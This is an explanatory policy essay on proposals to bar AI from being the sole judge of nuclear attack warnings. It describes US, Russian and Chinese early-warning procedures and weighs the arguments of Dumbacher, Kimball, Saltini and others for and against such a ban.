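# Proposals to bar AI from being the sole judge of a nuclear attack warning

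## How sensor data becomes an attack assessment

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, software and staff that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect missile launches and report them to its leaders. It is the first part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning, decide and send orders. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that artificial intelligence (AI) must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired U.S. Air Force general John Shanahan (2025) calls this nonbinding agreement encouraging but thinks it overshadows the harder problem that AI used at earlier stages may give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on to decide.

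The most consequential of those earlier stages is threat characterization, which official documents also call attack characterization. It is the judgment of whether detected objects are an attack, who sent them, how many weapons are coming and what their targets are. Some experts propose that AI could filter sensor data and combine readings from several sensors into one picture of the same objects (sensor fusion), but could never be the sole classifier. Under this rule, AI output alone could not settle whether there is an attack or how large it is; a human would have to judge independently. How much the rule would change depends on how software and people divide the work now, which is best documented for the United States.

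### Detection and tracking

The first step is to detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, which is visible in the infrared while the motor burns during the first few minutes of flight. The main American system for this is the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which combines satellites in geosynchronous orbit with sensors carried on other satellites in long elliptical orbits. The sensors in elliptical orbits can detect missiles launched from submarines in the far north, according to *Space Based Infrared System* (2010), an Air Force fact sheet. Each geosynchronous satellite carries a scanner, which continuously sweeps the earth for strategic launches, and a "step-starer," which returns quickly to chosen regions. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page from a Washington research institute, gives 10 seconds as the interval between images of the whole earth.

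Processors on the satellite do the first sorting. They pick out "detected events" and send them to the ground together with the unprocessed data, according to *Space Based Infrared System*, a U.S. Space Force fact sheet from March 2023. Ground staff or a second program can therefore go back to the scene the sensor recorded without relying on the satellite's selection, though it is unclear whether anyone would have time to do so in a crisis. The Space Force also says that newer ground software has made event messages more accurate and allowed a smaller crew. Automation has thus been reducing the number of people in this part of the chain for years, without any public mention of machine learning.

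The software builds a track from successive detections. Once its motor burns out, a ballistic missile coasts like a thrown stone, so its position and velocity at burnout largely determine where it will land. According to CSIS, SBIRS can identify a missile's type, burnout velocity, trajectory and likely point of impact.

An early prediction of where a missile will land can cover a wide area. A declassified Cold War record held by the National Security Archive describes how Soviet forces launched two missiles from a site in the Kurile Islands one March evening. The launches were not unusual, but the predicted impact "fan" for one of the two tracks included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Duty officers convened a formal threat assessment and closed it five minutes later, after determining that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The sensors had correctly detected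 real missiles, and the only uncertainty was where they were going.

### Radar confirmation and the count

American practice calls for warning staff to confirm an infrared detection with a second type of sensor that relies on a different physical effect. Confirming an attack this way is called dual phenomenology. Infrared sensors register heat, while radars register the echo of a radio pulse, so whatever causes an error in one is unlikely to cause a matching error in the other at the same time. Peter Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes dual phenomenology as a requirement of the American system, meant to minimize false positives and give decision-makers as much confidence as possible.

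The radars stand mostly along the northern approaches, including at sites in Alaska, Greenland and England. They steer their beams electronically in millionths of a second, so they can track many objects while searching for more. According to the U.S. Space Force fact sheet *Upgraded Early Warning Radars* (October 2020), the radar system must rapidly tell vehicle types apart and calculate their launch and impact points. The operation is "semi-automatic", and trained personnel monitor it, set its priorities and serve "as a final check of the validity of warnings".

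An older radar in North Dakota has "attack characterization" in its name, and according to U.S. Space Force's *Perimeter Acquisition Radar Attack Characterization System* (2020), it supplies "attack characterization data" to the national system for warning and attack assessment. Official usage therefore applies the term to a radar's output before anyone at a command centre has judged it. The upgraded radars send their characterization data to the warning centres, the Pentagon's command centre and U.S. Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces. Several headquarters can thus receive a computed picture of the attack at the same time, before people have decided whether it is accurate.

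Radar confirmation has gaps. Hays points out that the United States closed its southward-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves it more exposed to missiles from that direction. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre and fly lower than ballistic warheads, appear on radar late in their flight. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller (2021) suggest that two different types of space sensor might one day supply the double confirmation for such weapons. That would keep the principle of double confirmation, but the two sensors would have more in common than an infrared satellite and a ground radar do.

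Both kinds of sensor contribute to the raid size, the number of missiles or warheads judged to be in the attack. Satellites count burning motors, and radars count the objects in flight afterwards. The two counts can differ because one missile can release several warheads and decoys. Software has to match the tracks so that no object is counted twice, and reject decoys and atmospheric effects. Hays adds that fusion must preserve the corroborated indications from independent sensors. If the merged picture no longer shows which sensor supplied which track, an assessor cannot tell whether two sensors agree or a single error has spread. A person can still check the tracks one by one when there are only a handful of missiles, but when there are several hundred, software in practice computes the raid size.

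### The human assessment and the conference

People take over at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, where a satellite detection triggers an alert. According to Hruby and Miller, analysts then work to confirm that the detection is genuine, look for corroboration from the radars, and validate the calculated trajectory and target. The information goes quickly to military and political leaders if the analysts believe the threat is real, and goes no further if they judge it an error.

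*Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the procedure in more detail. The NORAD Command Director contacts sensor sites around the world directly, while the Pentagon's National Military Command Center opens a conference call with the other command posts. The director then tells everyone on the call whether the launch threatens North America. The outline of this procedure matches the 2021 account.

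The result is an attack assessment, a formal statement with a level of confidence attached. That confidence depends partly on whether the sensors are working properly and agree with each other, and partly on things no sensor measures. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Rana Agahi (2026) argues that telling a launch from a genuine threat takes an understanding of the political and military context that AI systems may lack. She describes present systems as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the data and assessing the threat. The human contribution can also be simple. During one Cold War false alarm, described in another record at the National Security Archive, command-post displays showed 220 intercontinental missiles, but NORAD assessed that there was no attack because the warning sensors themselves were reporting nothing.

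The assessment reaches the president through a series of conference calls. In the early calls, participants evaluate the warning data. If the indications of an attack grow stronger, a missile attack conference follows to confirm the details of the launch and coordinate a response. The last call is for overseeing the transmission of orders. According to Hays, these calls connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, and each follows a script.

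Escalating an alert can set military aircraft in motion well before a president decides anything. In the 220-missile alarm, Pacific Command began launching its airborne command post simply because a threat assessment conference had convened. On the evening of the Kurile launches, the president's emergency command aircraft began to roll in the same minute as the call. Dual phenomenology protects the assessment, but the alert can begin earlier, on data from a single sensor. Hays thinks an SBIRS indication alone might be enough to wake the president.

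### Attack, attacker and size

Characterization involves three judgments, each based on different evidence. The hardest to settle by measurement is whether the objects are an attack at all, because states also launch missiles for tests and training, and objects in orbit can resemble warheads. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* recounts that in October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile. The predicted impact point and agreement between sensors help with this judgment, but a missile heading for North America could still have been launched by accident.

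Analysts identify the attacker mostly from the launch point. If a missile comes from a known silo field, the location is nearly enough to identify who launched it. If it comes from the open ocean, the location doesn't show which country launched it, so analysts must rely on the missile's type, perhaps by comparing its infrared signature with those of earlier launches.

Size seems the simplest of the three to assess, since it is a count, and it affects everything else. A low count is evidence against an attack. According to bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a warning of five missiles in 1983 partly because he thought Americans were unlikely to attack with so few. The count also indicates what a state stands to lose by waiting. A few warheads cannot destroy a large arsenal, but several hundred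 aimed at silos and command posts might remove much of the capacity to retaliate. Size also affects the choice of response. American planners keep limited options and calibrated signals alongside full-scale strikes, and a president who believes that two missiles are coming will consider different options from one who believes that two hundred are.

A system could correctly detect an attack and still cause terrible harm by miscounting the incoming weapons. A rule on classification therefore has to cover raid size as well as whether an attack is under way.

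### The minutes available

Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack. The upper figure is close to the full flight time of a land-based missile. For submarine-launched, regional and hypersonic weapons, he says "only minutes". The range for intercontinental missiles has hardly changed since the first American missile-warning radars, which dated from 1959 and were designed to give 15 to 25 minutes of warning, according to *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*.

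Only part of this time is available for assessment. Hruby and Miller estimate that leaders would have about 15 minutes to decide in an attack by intercontinental missiles. In the best case of 30 minutes, that leaves about 15 minutes for detection, radar confirmation, assessment, the conference calls and the sending of orders combined. In the worst case it leaves none, so either these steps or the decision must be shortened. Duty officers needed five minutes to assess the Kurile launches, but they were dealing with two missiles from a familiar site in peacetime. Five minutes might be most of the time available in a submarine attack.

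How much these minutes matter depends on policy. Launch on warning allows retaliation after an attack is detected but before it lands. Hays distinguishes it from two slower options, waiting for the first nuclear detonations (which he calls launch under attack) and riding out the whole strike before replying. American plans contain elements of all three, and Washington deliberately leaves adversaries unsure which it would follow. Under either slower option, the absence of explosions would show that a warning was false. Launch on warning doesn't wait for that evidence, so the assessment has to be correct when the president hears it. Hays describes this option as retaliation upon "unambiguous confirmation of a large-scale nuclear attack", which makes the size of the attack part of the condition for launching.

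U.S. doctrine, as Shanahan quotes it, requires warning to be "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring". Accuracy and timeliness conflict because each further check by an analyst leaves the president less time to decide. Most of the interest in faster software stems from this conflict.

### Russia and China

Far less is public about the other two large nuclear powers, and the fullest description, from Hruby and Miller, dates from 2021. Russia, like the United States, detects launches with infrared satellites and corroborates them with ground radars, but its reporting procedure is different. When the Russian system records a launch, it automatically sends a warning to the leadership. A human operator reports through a separate channel that the warning has gone out, and can argue for blocking its further transmission as a suspected error. On this account, the Russian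 operator intervenes after the warning has been sent, whereas an American analyst assesses the sensor data before a warning reaches the leaders. A rule against a sole classifier would therefore require more change to the Russian procedure than to the American one.

In 2021, China still relied entirely on ground-based sensors. Russia had announced in 2019 that it was helping China build a warning system, which analysts expected to include satellites. The Chinese government does not disclose how it processes a warning or who must approve one. Hruby and Miller cite studies that find Chinese concern about missing a real attack and a resulting desire for better warning systems. That concern gives China a reason to value sensitivity over caution.

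### Fixed rules and machine learning

The software described so far may use fixed rules or machine learning. Fixed-rule programs follow if-then instructions written by people, and they fail when they meet a condition that no rule covers. Machine learning infers patterns from example data and gives probabilistic answers. It can cover many more conditions, but it can fail badly in situations unlike its training data, and often nobody can establish why it gave a particular answer. There are no training examples from real nuclear attacks and very few from warning system failures, so Hruby and Miller expect that developers would have to add simulated data.

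The Space Force does not disclose in its fact sheets what kind of software distinguishes one vehicle type from another. Hruby and Miller thought in 2021 that NORAD's operators were "potentially already" using AI to assemble their common picture, and the military has since looked into further uses. Shanahan, writing in September 2025, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Both can be right if the AI is in intelligence and surveillance systems that feed the warning chain but are not formally part of it. Shanahan considers AI's spread into those systems "all but certain" and warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know it is shaping what they see.

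## The case for a prohibition

Shanahan wants senior military and intelligence leaders to study how AI affects nuclear decisions, including through systems outside NC3. He doesn't propose a ban, but he accepts that their findings might justify "outright prohibitions" in some places. Other experts already want restrictions but disagree on what to restrict. Some would keep AI out of early warning, some would only keep it away from the launch mechanism, and some would cap the risk of an accidental launch and let each state decide how to stay below the cap.

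Most of the proposals start from the same complaint. Governments have come close to agreeing that a human must decide whether to launch, but *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that states have yet to define which specific actions must stay under human oversight. Some official pledges also cover actions that inform a launch decision, but governments have not listed those actions. A ban on letting AI alone judge an attack warning would name one of them.

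### The published proposals

None of the main proposals states that AI may filter and fuse sensor data but may never alone classify an attack or its size. The closest is in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), a Foreign Affairs article by Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Dumbacher argues that AI tools for integrating data should not replace the human operators who report on incoming ballistic missiles, and that the confirmation of a launch from satellite or radar data should stay "only partially automated". Together these demands come close to a ban on AI as the sole classifier, since software could do part of the work but a person would have to make the report.

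Elsewhere in the article Dumbacher goes further and lists early warning among the areas that should be "off-limits for AI". She would confine AI and automation in the nuclear command system to cybersecurity, business processes and analytics, and simple tasks such as switching on backup power. She is also wary of using AI to combine data sources, which the sole-classifier rule would allow. It is hard to see how operators could work beside AI data tools in a system that excludes AI. Perhaps she regards exclusion as the best outcome and a human reporter as the minimum. Or "partially automated" may refer to the older fixed-rule software, in which case she would allow no machine learning. She wants the restriction to last until engineers can prevent hallucination, in which a model confidently reports something that is not there, and spoofing, in which someone deliberately feeds it false signals.

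In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a policy brief for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry and Klein (2023) had already asked the United States to prohibit or very tightly constrain AI in the highest-risk areas of military decision-making. They want meaningful human control "at each step" of nuclear decision-making. They do not mention classification, but characterizing an attack is one of those steps, so a system that classified attacks by itself would break their rule. They also want people to understand the criteria any NC3 system uses to make decisions. Many machine-learning systems would fail that test even if a human checked their output.

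General principles are more common than rules. For example, the first of five principles that Lin (2025) offers policymakers is that humans remain the most essential element of nuclear command and control. An official could accept this principle and still disagree with Dumbacher about what software should do at a warning centre.

The call with the most prominent backers is the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Nobel laureates and other experts adopted it in July 2026 after a three-day meeting at the Vatican. They hold that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and they want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They do not mention early warning or the classification of attacks. Whether the treaty would bar AI from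 being the sole judge of a warning would depend on what negotiators considered reckless and whether they counted warning as part of command and control, as the United States does. Participants in an earlier laureates' assembly in Chicago asked for human control over any AI-linked "decision chain" relating to nuclear use, according to UChicago News. That wording is arguably stronger on this point, because a decision chain more naturally includes the assessment of a warning than a final decision does.

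Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, spoke at the Vatican meeting and was more specific. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) proposes that algorithms assisting early warning should remain "physically disconnected" from launch authority. He would also bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans, or new targets once a nuclear war had begun. He considers national policies and executive orders inadequate because they can be changed, and wants domestic legislation, along with coordinated action or a binding agreement among the nuclear-armed states. In a later editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) also proposes independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations.

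The November 2026 issue of his association's magazine, Arms Control Today, has two features on the subject, *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, 2026) and *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*. The first argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. A ban on AI as the sole classifier of a warning would be one way to do this, because it would specify what a warning centre's staff must do.

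Alice Saltini, a specialist in AI and nuclear decision-making, argues in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic results. She wants researchers to rate each use of AI by the technical properties of the model, its role in or near NC3, and the human control and backup systems around it. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could then agree on thresholds for high-risk uses. A binding threshold would work much like a moratorium on any use that exceeded it, at least until engineers made that use safer, though she does not call it one. In her early-warning example, an opaque vision model with no verification or backup would be very risky, while a similar model with its main faults largely fixed could be useful alongside other systems. An AI that is the sole judge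 of a warning has, by definition, no independent check, so it would probably fail her test.

### A ceiling on risk

Saltini has also proposed a numerical threshold. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) model it on the regulation of civil nuclear power. In 1986, American regulators set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The regulators illustrate this approach with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet but may use any device to do so. Saltini and Pan suggest, as an example, keeping the risk of accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million per year. A state could use any combination of people and machines that kept the risk below that figure.

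They would calculate the risk with an event tree, which starts from an initial fault and follows it through each safeguard that might stop it. Their example begins with an AI system hallucinating threat data. Other systems might correct the data automatically, or human operators might check it against the original sensor data. If both safeguards fail, the false data shapes a recommendation to strike.

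Suppose, for illustration, that a false attack appears once in ten years, other systems fail to correct it one time in a hundred, operators then miss it one time in ten, and a leader who receives it launches one time in ten. The annual risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times the suggested ceiling. Without the operators, it would be 1 in 10,000. On these figures, a ban on using AI as the sole judge cuts the risk by a factor of ten, but the system is still far too dangerous. If the operators missed nine false attacks in ten, the ban would cut the risk by only 10 percent.

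Saltini and Pan therefore think that a commitment to keep humans in the loop can create a false sense of security. However, nobody has reliable values for the probabilities in such a tree. Saltini and Pan concede that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, and that these techniques are weak at capturing human and organizational factors. An advantage of simply requiring human judgment is that a state could do so before anyone had settled those probabilities.

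| Proposal | What AI may do | What AI may not do | Systems covered | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a sole classifier | Filter and fuse sensor data | Settle alone whether there is an attack or how large it is | Early warning and attack assessment | Open: pledge, law or treaty |
| Dumbacher | Cybersecurity, business processes, simple support tasks | Replace the operators who report incoming missiles; fully automate confirmation | Early warning, command and control | U.S. government requirement, which other nuclear states should match |
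| Chaudhry and Klein | Limited tasks, under human control and by criteria people understand | Take over any step of nuclear decision-making | U.S. NC3 | U.S. policy: a prohibition or very strict limits |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | Not specified | Make the final launch decision; enter nuclear systems "recklessly" | Nuclear command, control and launch systems | Treaty |
| Kimball | Assist early warning | Connect to launch authority; select nuclear targets | Warning, launch and targeting systems | National law, with coordinated action or a binding agreement |
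| Saltini | Tasks in which a failure could not lead to catastrophe | Exceed agreed risk thresholds | NC3 and adjacent systems | Agreement among the five nuclear-weapon states |
| Saltini and Pan | Any task, if total risk stays under the ceiling | Push the risk of accidental launch above the ceiling | NC3 as a whole | U.S.–Chinese agreement first, then other states |

### Why disconnection is a different rule

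Kimball's proposal and a ban on a sole classifier both concern warning algorithms and aim to prevent an accidental nuclear war, but they apply at different stages. Kimball's proposal would disconnect the warning software from the weapons, so that a false alarm could not cause a launch unless a person acted. The ban would apply earlier, between the sensor data and the statement that reaches the president.

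Suppose an AI system misclassifies a cluster of space debris as two hundred warheads and sends the result straight to the president's conference call. The system has no connection to the missiles, so it complies with Kimball's rule, but the president may still order a launch because of the false warning. Under the sole-classifier rule, a human assessor would have to judge the data independently before anyone could tell the president that an attack was under way.

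A state could also break Kimball's rule while obeying the other one. It might require an officer to confirm every attack but wire the warning computer to release the weapons automatically on that confirmation, so that no human decided whether to launch. A state would need both rules to guard against both failures.

Kimball warns that leaders under stress may trust a computer's advice over their own judgment. He offers disconnection as just one example of the "firebreaks" that would stop automated systems from taking any step toward nuclear use or escalation without human approval. If negotiators counted an attack report as such a step, the wider proposal would cover classification too. Disconnection alone would still let AI assist early warning, with no limit on what it may conclude.

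### From control of launch to control of assessment

The main argument for the prohibition is that a promise of human control over launch is worth little without human control over the assessment. No single author sets it out step by step, but Dumbacher, Shanahan, and Chaudhry and Klein each supply parts of it. It can be put like this:

1. Leaders decide whether to retaliate on the basis of the attack assessment.
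2. If they want the option of launching before the missiles land, they have only minutes to decide.
3. In those minutes they cannot check the assessment for themselves.
4. So whoever makes the assessment largely settles the decision.
5. A state that wants humans to control the decision must therefore have humans control the assessment.

The word "largely" is needed because leaders also have other information. According to Dumbacher, American officials would look for unusual activity at foreign military sites, review recent statements by foreign leaders, and consult news and social media. A president could decide that an attack made no political sense and wait. But officers and officials choose which of this information to pass to their superiors and how to present it, and the assessment determines whether there is an emergency meeting. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a warning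 with "medium or high confidence" brings the president and advisers together, and the president may then decide to launch before anyone has conclusively established that the warning is genuine. Whoever assigns the level of confidence therefore has considerable influence over what follows.

States partly choose how little time they have to decide. The same article proposes a "decide-under-attack" posture, meant to replace a rushed decision with a deliberate one. Dumbacher also thinks accuracy should come before speed, since the United States could still retaliate after absorbing a strike. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly asks states to extend decision time and move away from launch on warning. If they did, a false assessment would be less dangerous and the prohibition would matter less, so it matters most for the states least willing to give up launch on warning.

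The argument depends most on the premise that leaders cannot check the assessment. If a president could look at the sensor data and see whether the missiles were real, it would matter much less who had classified them. A president with an extra half hour still could not interpret radar tracks, and would spend the time asking other people to look again. The warning system is meant to spare leaders this work, and according to another article in War on the Rocks, its sequence of steps keeps information from overwhelming senior decision-makers. They receive a conclusion because they could not use the data. Shanahan adds that in a real crisis there may be no time to question how AI shaped the analysis behind a recommendation.

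However, leaders cannot check a human assessment either. Presidents have depended on NORAD's judgment for decades, and nobody concludes from this that NORAD controls the American arsenal. The argument so far shows only that the assessor has great power, so proponents still need a reason to trust a person with that power more than a machine.

Supporters of a prohibition argue, in part, that a president can question a person. An officer can explain which sensors agree and what seems odd about the track, or admit to being unsure. Dumbacher points out that people often don't know why an AI system reached its conclusion, in which case the officer on the call can only repeat what the system reported. Chinese experts have raised the same problem. Lu Chuanying, whom Su and colleagues cite, argues that people could doubt the decisions of opaque AI in nuclear control systems during an emergency. A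 leader might then ignore a correct warning because nobody can explain it, which would also be a loss of control.

Proponents such as Chaudhry and Klein also expect such a system to be more prone to error than AI in other fields, because training data is scarce. This is a sound reason for caution, but it does not prove that people would do better, since no living warning officer has seen a nuclear attack either. People's advantage is that they can draw on knowledge from outside the warning system, such as the political context. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed the Soviet alarm of 1983, though a single case does not show how often other people would do the same.

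This advantage disappears if the human assessor sees only the software's conclusions. In a fictional scene in War on the Rocks, a sergeant at a Colorado base has always checked alarms against his sensor's settings and raw output. After a modernization programme introduces machine learning, he can no longer see the raw data, so he cannot test the system's report of an incoming missile. The software alone now classifies the warning, although a human is still present. For the prohibition to achieve its purpose, the assessor would need access to evidence that the AI had not already interpreted.

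Chaudhry and Klein think people are unlikely to contradict an AI system that reports a nuclear launch, whether or not the report is true. That strengthens the case for stopping such a report before it reaches the president, but it also means a human assessor might defer to the machine just as readily. The prohibition therefore works only if assessors are more willing than presidents to disagree with a machine. They might be, since they have technical training, practice with false alarms and a narrower question to answer.

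### Why the rule should name raid size

Of the proposals in the table, only the ban on a sole classifier mentions raid size. It would require humans to judge an attack's size as well as its existence, and there are good reasons to want both.

A rule that required a human to confirm only that an attack is under way could still allow the most dangerous mistake, which is for the software to overstate the attack's size. If a foreign crew launched one missile by accident and the software reported two hundred, the human assessor would see a real missile and correctly confirm that something was coming. This would be the only human check, and it would not correct the number. The president would then believe that a massive strike was on its way and that most of the country's land-based missiles would be gone within minutes. That belief would create pressure to launch immediately, when a single missile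 would have given the president every reason to wait and telephone the other government.

The missile count also helps people recognize a false alarm, as it helped Petrov. According to bidt, the report that reached him had passed the prescribed checks, and regulations required him to send it on. If the same fault had reported five hundred missiles instead of five, the warning would have looked much more like the attack Soviet officers had trained for, and he would have had one less reason to hesitate. An AI system that inflated the count could make a false alarm more frightening and harder to recognize.

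People also lose their role most easily in estimating raid size, because nobody can check several hundred tracks by hand in the time available. A workable rule could require an officer to make only a rougher judgment, such as whether there are a few missiles, dozens or hundreds, and whether the satellite and radar counts agree. That would leave small errors in the machine's count uncorrected, but a president's options are unlikely to depend on whether there are 210 missiles or 230.

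## The case that a prohibition is unnecessary or harmful

Most critics of restrictions on nuclear AI are arguing against broader rules than a ban on AI as the sole judge of an attack warning. Some oppose keeping AI entirely out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), while others see no point in forbidding AI to launch weapons. Not all of their arguments apply to the narrower rule.

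### A rule against something nobody plans

Peter W. Singer, a writer on war and technology, argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that no leader would hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment. He says that politicians are usually confident in themselves, that voters would punish anyone who proposed delegating the decision, and that authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to delegate. He also thinks militaries have little reason to ask for such systems, because they want AI for fast conventional fighting against moving targets, while planners choose most nuclear targets in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Singer considers measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic"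 and would prefer that governments regulate hypersonic weapons, which leave leaders less time to respond.

Singer is discussing launch decisions, and only some of his reasons apply to attack assessment. A president gives up no power when a program replaces a colonel in Colorado, because the president doesn't make the assessment in either case. Voters are unlikely to notice a software upgrade at a warning centre. Singer sees no need for speed in nuclear targeting, but warning does require it, and the hypersonic weapons that worry him give militaries a motive to automate the steps before the decision. His technical reasons apply better, because an AI assessor would also lack training data from a nuclear war and have to withstand an enemy who manipulated its inputs. But engineers may make progress on both problems, so these reasons can't show that no state will ever hand assessment over to AI.

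The Soviet system Perimeter is a partial counterexample. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) says its apparent purpose was to launch the remaining arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the General Staff. Ford believes Russia still operates it. Perimeter isn't an early-warning system, because it responds to detonations and not to missiles in flight, but on Ford's account a nuclear state did let machines determine that an attack had taken place.

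A critic could also say that the United States already has such a rule. Since 2022 it has promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Lin points out that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning information. He imagines a fully automated process that turns sensor data into a high-confidence recommendation for the leader. This would technically keep the promise, although the leader would have nothing else to go on. A ban on making AI the sole judge of a warning would forbid such a process.

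The best reply to the charge that a prohibition is redundant is that a rule is easiest to adopt when no one has to give anything up to follow it. In ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, the former White House official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department staff found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that. He says the pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had bigger things to worry about. Two years later China accepted a simpler version. Singer himself thinks Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would have considered the alternative. A similar promise would be much harder to obtain once a military had paid for automated assessment and cut the staff who used to do the work.

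A prohibition that states can accept today without giving anything up has no immediate effect. Its value depends on some state later being tempted to let AI alone judge an attack warning, probably because AI has become good at the task.

### Fewer false alarms

Opponents have a stronger argument about human error. People at warning centres get tired and frightened, and they have prejudices. Rautenbach (2022) argues in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that machine learning could assess far more data than an analyst, without anger, fear or bias. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* likewise suggests that AI's pattern recognition could help distinguish real attacks from false alarms. If so, keeping AI out of early warning would make an accidental war more likely.

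The historical record gives this argument some support. CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) records a January 2025 debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI in NC3. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who opposed the motion, recalled that in 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone noticing. He meant this as a warning about what the military would do with AI. Chris Andrews, the discussant, drew the opposite lesson, that people with such a record could use some help.

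Sankaran (2019) makes a version of the accuracy argument in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*. He proposes an algorithm that would generate arguments that an attack is not happening. Developers would train it on past false alerts, and it would test a new alert from several angles, including some outside the technical data. Leaders who feared starting a war by mistake would then have a reasoned case for restraint.

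In her stricter passages, Dumbacher proposes excluding all AI from early warning, which would rule out Sankaran's algorithm. A ban on AI as the sole judge of a warning would allow the algorithm if a person considered its findings and made the judgment. The algorithm would violate that ban only if it cancelled an alarm by itself.

To argue against the narrower ban, opponents would have to show that a machine judges better alone than with a human assessor. That is possible, because people sometimes distrust a machine that is performing well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz discusses this tendency, called algorithm aversion, in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). If assessors rejected correct warnings more often than they caught false ones, they would make the system less accurate.

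Real attacks are so rare that even an excellent classifier would usually be wrong when it reported one. A system that examined 1,000 launches and other events a year, and mistook a harmless one for an attack once in 10,000 times, would raise a false alarm about once a decade. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand per year, a thousand years of operation would produce about 100 false alarms and one true one. An assessor who independently rejected nine in ten of the false alarms would leave ten, at some risk of rejecting the true one. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how well the country could retaliate after a missed warning.

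It is also hard to establish that a machine is as accurate as its makers believe. Scharre stressed the lack of real wartime data, and Rautenbach concedes that machine learning can be brittle. He cites a program that consistently beat Atari video games but failed when researchers added one or two random pixels to the screen. In a fictional scenario from the European Leadership Network, a model trained on synthetic data has correctly detected every test launch, then signals a barrage of submarine-launched missiles that do not exist, and the operator has no time for further checks. The scenario isn't evidence of how often such failures would happen, but it illustrates why a perfect record on peacetime tests is a poor guide to performance in a crisis.

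In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer, which then reported an attack. Lin thinks an AI assigned to integrate all the sensor data and decide whether an attack was under way would "almost certainly" have mistaken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape contains just what the sensors would report in one. Someone had to look outside that data to find the error. This is a good objection to a classifier that receives only a merged data stream, but it is less convincing against AI in general. A program connected directly to the sensors could detect that they were reporting nothing, as NORAD's staff did in the 220-missile alarm.

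### More time to think

Tamburrini (2023) reports in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization* that the United States' National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended using AI to assist early warning, launch detection and sensor fusion. Supporters mainly hope to save time. Sarah Mineiro, who argued for the motion at CSIS, said that if machines processed the data, characterized the objects and worked out the flight paths, the president would have more time before impact to consider the consequences of a response. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, says that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to de-escalate, though she also warns of false positives. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation sees the same potential benefit if governments apply the tools correctly.

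Mineiro would use AI almost everywhere in NC3 except to authorize the automated release of weapons. She also insisted that AI must not replace human judgment, so it is unclear whether she would oppose a ban on AI as the sole classifier. She assigned characterization to the machines and described the human's task mainly as deciding what to do next. Her system would violate the ban unless an officer reviewed the characterization, and that review would use up some of the time saved. When the moderator, Heather Williams, asked whether one could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to a leader's picture of events and something went wrong, Mineiro said no.

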